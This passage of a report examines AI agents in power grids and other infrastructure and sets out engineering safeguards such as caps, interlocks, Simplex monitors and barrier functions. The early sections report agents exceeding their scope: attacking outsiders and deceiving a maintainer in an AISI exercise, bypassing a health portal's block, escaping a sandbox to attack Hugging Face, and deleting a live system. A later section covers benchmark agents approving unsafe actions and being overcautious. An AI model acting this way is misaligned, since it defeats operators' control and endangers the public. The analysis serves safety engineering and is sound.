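Rafy counts four prototypes that go further and carry out actions, though not necessarily on a real grid. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports that one of the four, GridMind, ran on standard test networks. X-GridAgent, another system in that survey, used a synthetic model of the Texas grid. The two surveys also disagree about GAIA, a model trained for dispatch, which Rafy lists as executing actions and Mylonas and colleagues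 list as not using tools. It is therefore hard to tell from these descriptions what an agent could do in a working control room.

### The argument for concern

People who worry about agents in infrastructure usually rely on three premises. Agents have exceeded their instructions, both in tests and on live computer systems. Operators are giving agents more access. And once an agent has access to infrastructure, an error that would otherwise affect only data can cause physical harm. The argument can be put as a simple product:

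harmful events per year = N × e × r × h

The number of harmful events a year is the number of tasks agents carry out, multiplied by the share in which an agent exceeds its scope, the share of those excesses that reach equipment, and the share of those that do harm. If agents carry out a million tasks a year, exceed their scope in one of every 1,000, reach equipment in one of every 100 of those cases, and do harm in one of every ten that reach it, they cause one harmful event a year. If operators then give agents ten times as many tasks and connect them so that one excess in ten reaches equipment, agents cause 100 harmful events a year, even though they exceed their scope at the same rate.

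These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But because the figures are multiplied, a low value for any one of them can make the argument fail, so each premise needs its own evidence.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered in July 2026 that agents in one of its cyber-security exercises had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to seek approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

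Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this is not an estimate of e for agents in general. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents reused material that earlier ones had left behind. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Errors in some prompts also made the task look impossible to solve within its scope, but agents in other runs overstepped despite having everything they needed to solve it as intended.

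AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The agents therefore went against their operators' intention more clearly than they broke any written rule. A power grid operator could make the same omission, since nobody writes down everything a trained engineer would refuse to do.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks talk of rogue agents obscures the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the same article Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies in effect that the pattern extends beyond one badly designed test. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

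In another case from 2026, the agent had apparently not been asked to hack anything. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine in Australia requested information from a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked the request, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal holds aggregated statistics, and officials do not believe the agent saw anyone's medical details. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

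The research task was ordinary, so Mitchell's remark does not apply to it. When the portal refused the agent, it looked for another way in, whereas a conventional program would usually stop or report an error. Engineers who build interlocks should note this difference. Detection was also slow. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

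In the largest incident, in July, agents that OpenAI had confined to a test environment without internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tuquero reports that independent investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

These cases are strong evidence that agents can exceed their scope on live systems. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because two of the three involved hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, and uneventful tasks go unreported. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. A utility could add monitoring more easily than it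 could correct the models.

### Kiro and the access that engineers grant

Operators are giving AI agents more access to software, but there is little evidence that they are doing the same with physical infrastructure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that people are letting agents do more online. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to intervene. Their forecast is plausible, but it does not show how many agents are in control rooms now.

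The best-known dispute over an agent's access concerns Amazon's AWS. In mid-December 2025, a system used by AWS customers was interrupted after engineers let Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent, make certain changes. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. One of the newspaper's four unnamed sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no colleague had to review its changes.

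Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the tool was working with a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a manual change. By its account, the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The company calls the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false". Amazon also objects to the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

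Amazon and the press disagree about the second event and how serious the first was, but less about what caused the first. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and the press also reported that the permissions were too broad. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion whatever the reason for it, which supports Amazon's position. However, the broad role only made the deletion possible. If the press account is right, the agent chose to delete a system in use to fix a fault, which an experienced engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated to do. Engineers do make such mistakes, and without figures for how often engineers and agents each make them, it is unclear which are more prone to them.

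Besides correcting the role, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which serve customers. A colleague can catch a badly chosen action even when the permissions are correct.

The case is a limited precedent for infrastructure, because a cost-reporting tool failed and no equipment did. But it shows that engineers at a company with long experience of automation could give an agent more access than they intended. The same step would also have different consequences in a power network. Engineers often repair cloud systems by rebuilding them, because software can recreate them from a saved description, but switching a local power network off and on again would cut off every customer connected to it.

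### From a wrong command to physical harm

A wrong command from software can cause physical harm, as it did in the 737 MAX crashes. An AI agent adds a new source of commands, and its mistakes are hard to recognise from the command alone.

Suppose two parallel power lines each carry 70 MW and have a capacity of 100 MW. One shows a maintenance warning, and an operator tells an AI agent to clear it. The agent opens the line, which clears the warning but shifts the load to the other line. That line now carries 140 MW, so its relay disconnects it and the customers at the far end lose their supply. Software that checked only whether the command had the right format and named a real line would have allowed it. Rafy argues more generally that permission to use a tool does not settle whether a particular command is safe in the grid's present state.

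Agents are too slow to replace relays or turbine governors, because a language model needs seconds to write a request and a relay acts well before then. They fit the slower layers of control, where people and programs choose setpoints, plan switching and configure devices. Harm would most likely come from those decisions, and some of it would occur long after the agent had finished. For example, a wrong relay setting might go unnoticed until a lightning storm causes a fault.

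### Objections

None of the physical failures in earlier sections involved an agent, but this is little evidence that agents are safer than the argument implies unless we know how many could have caused an accident. If agents have operated for a total of n years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per agent per year, at 95 per cent confidence. If 100 agents had each been connected to equipment for a year, that upper limit would be 3 per cent a year, and a later fleet of 1,000 could have 30 accidents a year without contradicting the record. After 100,000 years of operation without an accident, the same fleet could expect at most one in about 33 years. The present total is unknown and probably small. Poor records would also make it hard to identify an agent's part in a failure.

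A stronger objection is that most uses are still advisory, as the papers from the Texas grid operator and PJM indicate. This makes r small in the product above, and is probably the main reason to expect few accidents soon. The objection would weaken if operators came to accept suggestions out of habit, an automation bias that Rafy warns about. Rafy also notes that the risk changes when software turns a recommendation directly into a command. Either change could happen without a utility announcing that it has put an agent in control.

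Older safety systems also limit what an agent can do to the process. Relays, pressure-relief valves and railway interlocks work regardless of an agent's goals, and researchers design agents to rely on them. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system for process plants in which one agent proposes corrective actions and a simulation tests whether they would violate an interlock or leave the permitted range. If no safe plan emerges in time, the plant's safety system takes over.

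This objection is strong for explosions and wrecked turbines but weaker for lost service, because protection mostly guards equipment. An agent that opened 30 breakers on a local network, each supplying 2,000 homes, would cut off 60,000 homes without damaging a transformer or triggering any relay. The agent must also be unable to change the protection itself. Relay settings are files that engineers update, and an agent that can edit them can remove the limit meant to contain its mistakes.

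The objections are therefore better reasons to think the risk is low today than to think it is low in principle. In incidents like those of 2026, a utility that uses an agent to summarise alarms risks little more than a bad summary, but one that gives an agent an engineer's account cannot assume the same.

### Simulated control rooms

Researchers can test agents on simulated equipment without endangering anyone. Because a language model can explain a bad decision fluently, *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) recalculates the physical result of each answer and leaves the agent's explanation out of the score.

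Mylonas and colleagues built a language-model assistant that works with a model of the Greek transmission grid and historical measurements. Conventional software sits between the language model and its tools and enforces four rules, one of which is that an operator must approve any action with effects outside the analysis. In 1,416 runs with four different language models, the software enforced the rules every time. When the researchers removed the software, the main language model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without getting it.

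In the second result, the test requests called for those actions and no step remained for consulting an operator, so it is less alarming than it sounds. It does show that the limit came from the software and not from the model. The first result can also mislead, because a clean record in n independent runs is compatible with a compliance rate as low as 0.05^(1/n), which for 1,416 runs is about 99.8 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 requests a day would produce about two violations a day. This is probably too pessimistic for a rule in conventional code, which tends either to work or to contain a bug that particular inputs trigger. The researchers limit their own figure to their fixed set of tasks.

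A program that checks an agent's commands can also approve unsafe ones if its model of the grid is wrong. Rafy tested a program that simulates each proposed command before releasing it. It stopped all 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials that simulated an attack. The commands came from a random generator set to choose unsafe ones 84 per cent of the time, so the test does not measure how often a real agent would propose them. The program also judged each command with the same grid model that had defined which ones were unsafe. When Rafy made the true capacity of the lines 20 per cent lower than the program assumed, it accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe commands. For example, if a line is recorded as able to carry 100 MW but can carry only 80 MW, the program will accept a command that puts 90 MW on it.

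*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for agents. In a simulated local electricity network with 26 solar installations, agents had to decide whether some installations could export more power without raising the voltage too far. Some of the data was false. A simple program that did not check the data approved every unsafe request, and Xia had expected the agents to do the same. But three Claude models released in 2026 caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests, mostly because they compared the data with readings from customers' meters before deciding.

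The agents did less well when the network's records contained errors about how equipment was connected. The smallest model, Haiku, then caused violations in 4 of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet in 1 and Opus in none. A misleading note saying that checks were unnecessary led to three more unsafe approvals in 87 requests. The agents were also too cautious. In safe cases with correct data, they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra solar power requested, whereas the simple program combined with an independent check released 96 per cent.

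Apart from the false data and the note, these results involved no sustained attempt to manipulate the agents. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of language models running a simulated nuclear control room in hostile sessions. Depending on the model, between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of these sessions ended with the plant losing a critical safety function. The figures do not predict how often a real plant would fail, because the plant was a simplified simulation and every session was hostile. They do show that having agents check one another does not by itself make a team safe.

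Simulations can show that a failure is possible and how two designs compare under the same conditions, but they are poor predictors of how often the failure will happen, because researchers fill them with difficult cases. Roughly half of Xia's requests were unsafe, for example, while most requests on a well-run network are presumably safe. Agents may also behave differently in a test than on real equipment. AISI could not determine when its agents had distinguished the real internet from the exercise. An agent that mistook a live substation for a simulation would be dangerous even if it had excellent test scores.

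### Stormbreaker

To address some of these difficulties, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in simulated power systems and other operational technology settings. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced it on 16 July but gave no test results. Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, which utilities and suppliers can use to measure how easily an attacker could manipulate an AI model or extract private data from it (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026).

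Stormbreaker supports two kinds of experiment. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or simulated environment, and measures the effect. A utility could test, for instance, whether an agent that behaves well with read-only tools still does so with a tool that opens breakers. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. If an alarm assistant picks out the critical alarm among 40 others but misses it among 80, its limit in that set-up is between 40 and 80, and the utility knows not to rely on it in a major storm.

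The number of set-ups to test grows quickly. Four models, four versions of the instructions, three sets of tools and five environments make 240 combinations, and testing each one 50 times would take 12,000 runs. If a supplier updates its model every few months, each update would make some of those results out of date. Testers will have to choose which combinations to try, and a failure may occur in one they left out.

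A good result on such a testbed would apply only to a simulated site. *ADMITBench* (2026), a set of test cases for language models that advise industrial plants, warns users not to treat its scenarios as operating instructions. It says any deployment would also need, among other things, a site-specific safety review, validated models of the plant, operator training and someone accountable for approving the advice.

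## Technical limits on what a controller can do

A testbed such as Stormbreaker shows how a controller behaves in the situations its testers chose. Engineers can also restrict what the controller can do, which prevents some harmful actions even in situations nobody tested. The simplest restriction is an upper limit on the controller's output, and the most elaborate is a second controller that takes over before the first one does harm. A water tank can illustrate most of these restrictions. A controller fills the tank through a motorised valve. The water level must not exceed 10 m, and it rises by up to 0.2 m a minute when the valve is fully open.

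### Caps on size, speed and total

A cap on size replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this clamping:

output = max(lowest, min(highest, command))

If a tank's valve is limited to 60 per cent open and the controller commands 85, the valve opens only to 60. A rate cap limits how much the output may change in a minute, and a cumulative cap limits the total over an hour or a day.

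The tank can still overfill under each of these caps. Starting from 5 m with the valve fully open, the water reaches the limit in 25 minutes. If flow is proportional to opening, the 60 per cent cap extends this to about 42 minutes. A rate cap of 10 percentage points a minute delays full opening by ten minutes and has no effect after that. A cumulative cap that admits 3 m of water in any hour protects a tank that starts the hour at 5 m, but not one that starts at 8 m. Boeing's designers left a similar gap on the 737 MAX by capping each activation but not the total.

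The caps fail in these cases because they restrict the command without accounting for the level. But a cap that needs no sensor cannot act on a false reading, so some of the most dependable limits are physical. An overflow pipe that can carry as much water as the inlet holds the level down whatever the software does. The Taum Sauk reservoir had no such overflow. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises designers to favour simple technical measures over complex ones, and to keep measures such as relief valves even where they have a highly reliable electronic system.

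### Interlocks and restricted access

Unlike a cap, an interlock depends on the state of the equipment. For example, an interlock stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. HSE distinguishes interlocks, which block an action in advance, from trips, which act once a measurement has passed a safe limit. On the tank, an interlock could keep the inlet valve shut while an inspection hatch is open, and a trip could close the valve when the water is too high. An interlock releases by itself when its condition clears, but HSE says a trip should not reset itself without good justification, presumably because something has already gone wrong by the time a trip acts.

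An interlock blocks only the combinations that somebody thought to forbid. Ten valves, each open or closed, have 1,024 possible combinations of positions. Engineers can easily check every pair of valves, but they may miss a hazard that arises only when four valves are in particular positions.

Least-privilege access limits a controller regardless of the equipment's state. For AI systems, CISA and its partners recommend that the operational network push data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in. A model that forecasts the town's water use would receive a copy of the tank's readings but have no path to the valve. CISA and its partners also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of people and other machines.

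If the water company wants the forecast to influence the filling, it could let the model write only the target level and clamp that value between 4 and 8 m. The model could not then change the 10 m limit or the program that enforces it. It could still set the target to 4 m on the evening of a large fire, because access rules restrict what a program can change but don't ensure that its changes are sensible.

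### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state. It may be as simple as a trip, but engineers build it to a stated reliability. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both standards grade each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL).

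For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the grade depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from an industry group, lists the bands:

| Level | Fails on | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
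| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A function that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, has no separate demands to count. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives a second table for such functions, in failures per hour.

The levels allow a rough estimate of how often an accident will happen. HSE assumes that an ordinary control system fails, at best, once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If every such failure would overfill the tank, a safety function that fails on 1 in 300 demands reduces overflows to one in roughly 3,400 years. If the tank relies instead on an operator responding to an alarm, HSE typically assumes that the person fails on 1 demand in 10, which gives an overflow about every 114 years.

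These probabilities describe random hardware failures and don't account for a safety function that works perfectly but has the wrong setting. The upper probe at Taum Sauk was higher than parts of the wall, so it would always have acted too late, even with no fault. HSE relies on managed procedures for specification, design and maintenance to prevent such errors, and failure rates don't measure how well a company follows those procedures.

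### A monitor that takes over in time

A trip at a fixed level protects the tank only if enough time remains to close the valve. Runtime assurance starts from this question of time. A simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller and takes over before the system can leave the region from which recovery is possible. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It has four parts:

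- the primary controller, which may be a person, a large program or a neural network
- a backup controller, simple enough to verify, which can bring the system to safety
- a monitor, which compares the state of the system with a safety boundary
- decision logic, which determines whose command reaches the equipment

On the tank, the backup controller simply closes the valve, which takes 5 minutes. If water enters at the full rate until the valve is shut, the level rises by another 0.2 × 5 = 1 m. The monitor must therefore act by 9 m. In general,

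switching level = limit − fastest rise × time needed to stop

A real monitor needs a further allowance for the delay between readings and for sensor error. If it reads the level once a minute, the water may rise 0.2 m between readings. If the sensor may also be wrong by 0.1 m, the switching level is 10 − 0.2 × 6 − 0.1 = 8.7 m.

On these assumptions, a tank at 9.5 m that is filling at full speed is within its limit but will overflow whatever the backup does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a wall but is two feet away and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. A designer therefore has to keep the system within a smaller region than the written limit allows.

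The monitor can use a boundary that engineers calculated beforehand, such as 9 m, or it can simulate the backup's action at every step. Suppose the level is 9.4 m and the controller asks for a rise of 0.05 m a minute. The monitor calculates that the level will be 9.45 m after a minute and that closing the valve then would add 0.25 m, for a total of 9.7 m, so the monitor accepts the command. If the controller asks for the full 0.2 m a minute, the forecast is 9.6 + 1.0 = 10.6 m, and the monitor closes the valve instead. A monitor using the fixed boundary would have closed the valve at 9 m in either case.

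Simulation makes better use of the tank but depends on the forecast. If a pump that draws water from the tank stops while the valve is closing, the level rises faster than the monitor calculated. Hobbs and colleagues note that such forecasts become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they extend.

The designer also has to decide when the primary controller regains control of the valve. If it does so as soon as the level drops below 9 m, it may start filling again at once, and the valve will open and close repeatedly until it wears out. A latched monitor keeps control until a separate condition holds, for example until the level has fallen to 8 m or a person has checked the tank.

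Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because the safety proof covers only the simple parts, so engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain or replace the primary controller. In the earlier dispatch example, a learned controller ran unit A in its forbidden band whenever the saving exceeded the penalty. A monitor could reject every setpoint between 40 and 60 MW, however large the saving.

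Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the whole job, because the monitor adds cost, more components that can fail and more openings for intruders. Several monitors on one machine can also conflict. In one of their examples, an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. A design that deals with the most critical danger first may make the aircraft climb away from the ground and into the forbidden airspace. Designers can combine the monitors into one system that searches for a manoeuvre avoiding both dangers, but a combined system costs more and takes longer to develop.

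### The record of Auto GCAS

Automatic train protection follows the same principle as Simplex, with the driver as the primary controller and the brakes as the backup. The US Air Force has published unusually detailed information about its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continually simulates this one manoeuvre over a digital map of the terrain, and starts it when the simulated path would touch the ground or a buffer above it.

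Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, reports that the test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By 2016 the software was installed on more than 600 Air Force F-16s and had saved four pilots. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, credits it with saving ten pilots in nine aircraft by August 2020. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in April 2026, according to Teichmann's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

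This is good evidence that runtime assurance can work outside a laboratory, but it does not establish a very low failure rate. After 1,670 recoveries without a failure, the true rate could, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about 3 ÷ 1,670, or 0.18 per cent. That would meet SIL 2. Testing alone would need about 3,000 recoveries without a failure to show SIL 3, and about 30,000 to show SIL 4, all under conditions like those in service. The list of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

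### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either leaves the controller alone or overrules it completely. A control barrier function restricts the controller gradually as danger approaches. The designer defines a safety margin h, which is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit, and requires that

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink no faster than α times its present size. For the tank, the simplest margin is h = 10 − level. It shrinks exactly as fast as the water rises, so the condition becomes

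rate of rise ≤ α × (10 − level)

With α at 0.2 per minute, the two designs treat the tank as follows:

| Level | Fastest rise under the barrier condition | Simplex, switching at 9 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.4 m a minute, so no restriction in practice | Controller free |
| 9 m | 0.2 m a minute | Valve starts to close |
| 9.5 m | 0.1 m a minute | Valve closing or shut |
| 9.9 m | 0.02 m a minute | Valve closing or shut |
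| 10 m | 0 | Valve shut |

If the controller always fills as fast as the condition permits, the margin shrinks exponentially. Starting from 1 m, it is 0.37 m after five minutes and 0.14 m after ten, and it never quite reaches zero. At each step a small optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the one the controller wanted:

minimise (actual command − desired command)², subject to the barrier condition

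At 9.5 m, a request for 0.15 m a minute becomes 0.1, while a request for 0.05 passes unchanged.

The constant has to suit the valve. Suppose the valve reduces the inflow steadily over its 5 minutes, so that the rate of rise can fall by 0.04 m a minute every minute. At 9 m and full inflow, the permitted rate falls by α × 0.2 = 0.04, which the valve can just follow. With α at 0.5, the restriction begins only at 9.6 m, and the permitted rate then falls by 0.1 every minute. The valve cannot keep up. Even if it closes at full speed, it lets in another 0.5 m and the tank reaches 10.1 m. A better margin includes the water that will enter during closing:

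h = 10 − level − r² ÷ (2 × 0.04)

where r is the present rate of rise. The last term has the same form as a train's braking distance. At full inflow it equals 0.5 m, so the margin is already zero at 9.5 m, and a filter that uses it begins to close the valve before then.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of a control barrier function with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first use of the method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The software blended the pilot's commands with safe ones near the limits of what the aircraft could do. Tests on one research aircraft show that the calculations can run in flight, but the method has no service record like that of Auto GCAS.

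Engineers disagree about whether switching to a backup or using a filter gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate abrupt changes, or chatter, with switching to a backup and describe barrier filters as smooth. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say that safety filters introduce chatter. Both may be right, since the output of a filter that is smooth in theory can change abruptly when a computer recalculates it at intervals from noisy measurements.

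Jäger and colleagues see a different drawback in Simplex, which is that it confines the controller to the region that engineers have certified for the backup. If they could prove the tank's backup safe only up to 8 m, the monitor would have to switch there, even though switching at 9 m would be safe. Their own design, for a mobile robot, enlarges the region by keeping several verified backups and switching between them as circumstances change. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was running it.

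### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards that each fail on 1 per cent of demands fail together on 0.01 per cent, as in the earlier table of sensors, provided that their failures are independent. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. With p for the failure probability and β for the shared fraction,

probability that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

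The first term is 0.1 per cent and the second is about 0.008 per cent, so both safeguards fail on about 0.11 per cent of demands, eleven times as often as if they were independent. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind, exposed to the same cause, would reduce this only to 0.1 per cent. Keeping two safeguards but cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it to 0.02 per cent.

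The 61508 Association works through a realistic example of a system that protects a plant from high pressure with three pressure transmitters, duplicated logic and two shut-off valves. By its formulas, a single valve would fail on a little under 1 per cent of demands. If a tenth of valve failures are assumed to affect both valves, the pair fails on 0.105 per cent of demands, which is very close to the figure in the invented example. The valves account for about four-fifths of the system's failures and the logic for less than 1 per cent, so better logic would hardly reduce the total.

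The complete system divides the risk by 777 in the first version of the calculation. The standard's guidance sets a larger shared fraction for three components than for two, which lowers the figure to 717. It falls to 295 when the Association also allows for faults that the yearly tests miss, which remain until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition. All three results count as SIL 2, although the system fails about 2.6 times as often in the last as in the first.

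HSE recommends defences that reduce the shared fraction, including different technologies, separate wiring and separate maintenance procedures. A power cut that stops the main controller also stops a system that pumps in coolant, but a spring can still close a valve.

Safeguards can also depend on the same data. Suppose the tank's controller would overfill it once in ten years because of a software error, and once in ten years because the level sensor sticks at a low reading. A monitor that has its own sensor and fails on 1 per cent of demands reduces overflows from one in five years to one in 500. If the monitor uses the controller's sensor instead, it still stops 99 per cent of the overflows caused by software errors, but the tank overflows about once in ten years because the monitor receives the same false reading whenever the sensor sticks.

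This arithmetic applies to any controller, including an AI agent. Xia, writing about language-model agents for local electricity networks, argues that a check that relies on the agent's own data cannot independently confirm that an action is safe. CISA and its partners suggest alternative sensor readings as one safeguard when an AI updates control logic.

Auto GCAS can act when the pilot is unconscious, but AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, says it relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database. Hobbs and colleagues describe the danger that a navigation failure could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and will not act if a supporting subsystem has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears.

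### Emergencies, false trips and wrong models

A limit that makes sense in normal conditions can block an action needed in an emergency. The 20 MW battery in the first section may change its output by only 5 MW a minute. If a large power station fails, the grid needs help within seconds, but the limit lets the battery add less than 1 MW in the first ten seconds. The limit is still needed because the local line is weak, but the grid company could allow a faster response when the frequency falls below, say, 49.5 Hz, if it first checks how much the line can carry. A false low reading would also trigger the faster response, so the trigger needs its own frequency meter.

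Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for flying close to the ground, though this mode gives less protection. The system also does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. Such exceptions are practical, but each one removes the limit in a particular situation, and designers can list only the situations they foresee.

False trips are more common because a monitor checks so often. One that checks the tank every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it raises a false alarm on one check in 100,000, it closes the valve needlessly about five times a year. With a real danger once in 11 years, there would be about 60 false trips for every justified one. Each false trip also does some harm. If the town draws the tank down by 0.05 m a minute, a valve that closes at 9 m and stays closed leaves the town without water after three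 hours. Power grids have ride-through rules because unnecessary disconnections can bring down other equipment.

People also stop trusting a safeguard that interferes. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its requirements were therefore, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They gave up some safety margin so that pilots would accept the system. This was probably right, since a system with larger margins would have protected nobody once pilots had switched it off. By contrast, a lift door that reopens for no reason delays people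 by only a few seconds, so its designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid closing on a person.

The last objection is that a proof of safety applies to a mathematical model, and the equipment may behave differently. Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantees are invalid when the difference is significant. If the tank's valve has aged and now takes 8 minutes to close, longer than the calculation assumed, the level rises by 1.6 m after the monitor acts at 9 m, and reaches 10.6 m.

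Designers can prove safety for a range of conditions instead of a single set. If the valve may take up to 8 minutes and the level may rise by up to 0.25 m a minute, the monitor must act by 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8 m. The company gives up another metre of storage for a guarantee that still holds if the valve slows with age. Designers cannot extend the range indefinitely, because a monitor that allows for every conceivable fault would keep the tank nearly empty.

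Some of the assumptions concern other people's equipment. In the component-based version of Simplex, the guarantee for each part holds only if the other parts behave as guaranteed. The tank's proof holds only if the level rises by no more than 0.2 m a minute, which depends on the pumping station upstream. If the water company installs a larger pump there, the proof fails, even though the tank and its software have not changed.

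Regular tests can reveal some of these changes. In the valve-failure data that the 61508 Association uses, slow operation accounts for 11 per cent of failures and internal leakage for 15 per cent. The Association's example test times the valve as it closes, which detects slow operation, but does not check for leaks. A leaking valve would pass the test, and the tank would keep filling after the monitor had shut the valve at 9 m.

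## Human approval, override and shutdown

If the tank's valve leaks, an operator who notices the rising water can still switch off the pump. Companies rely on operators to step in like this in most of the systems described so far. On 14 August 2003, the operators of the grid in northern Ohio had the authority to prevent a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people, but for most of that afternoon they did not know anything was wrong.

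### Approval, supervision and advance limits

People can approve each of a system's actions, supervise it with the power to intervene, or set its limits in advance. If the person does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, while a supervised system goes ahead. A system with preset limits acts within them at once, whether or not anyone is watching.

GridOptions, a tool in use in a European-style grid control room, requires operators' approval. It offers them several plans for preventing overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, and they decide what to do and carry it out themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based decision tools in such a control room. A dispatch program sends out its schedule every few minutes unless the operators supervising it override it. Relays are controlled only by limits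 set in advance.

One system can combine these forms. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) describes an assistant for air traffic controllers that is confined to supporting tasks by predefined rules. Veyrié and Kebir held workshops with expert controllers to find out what those limits should be and when tasks should pass between controller and assistant.

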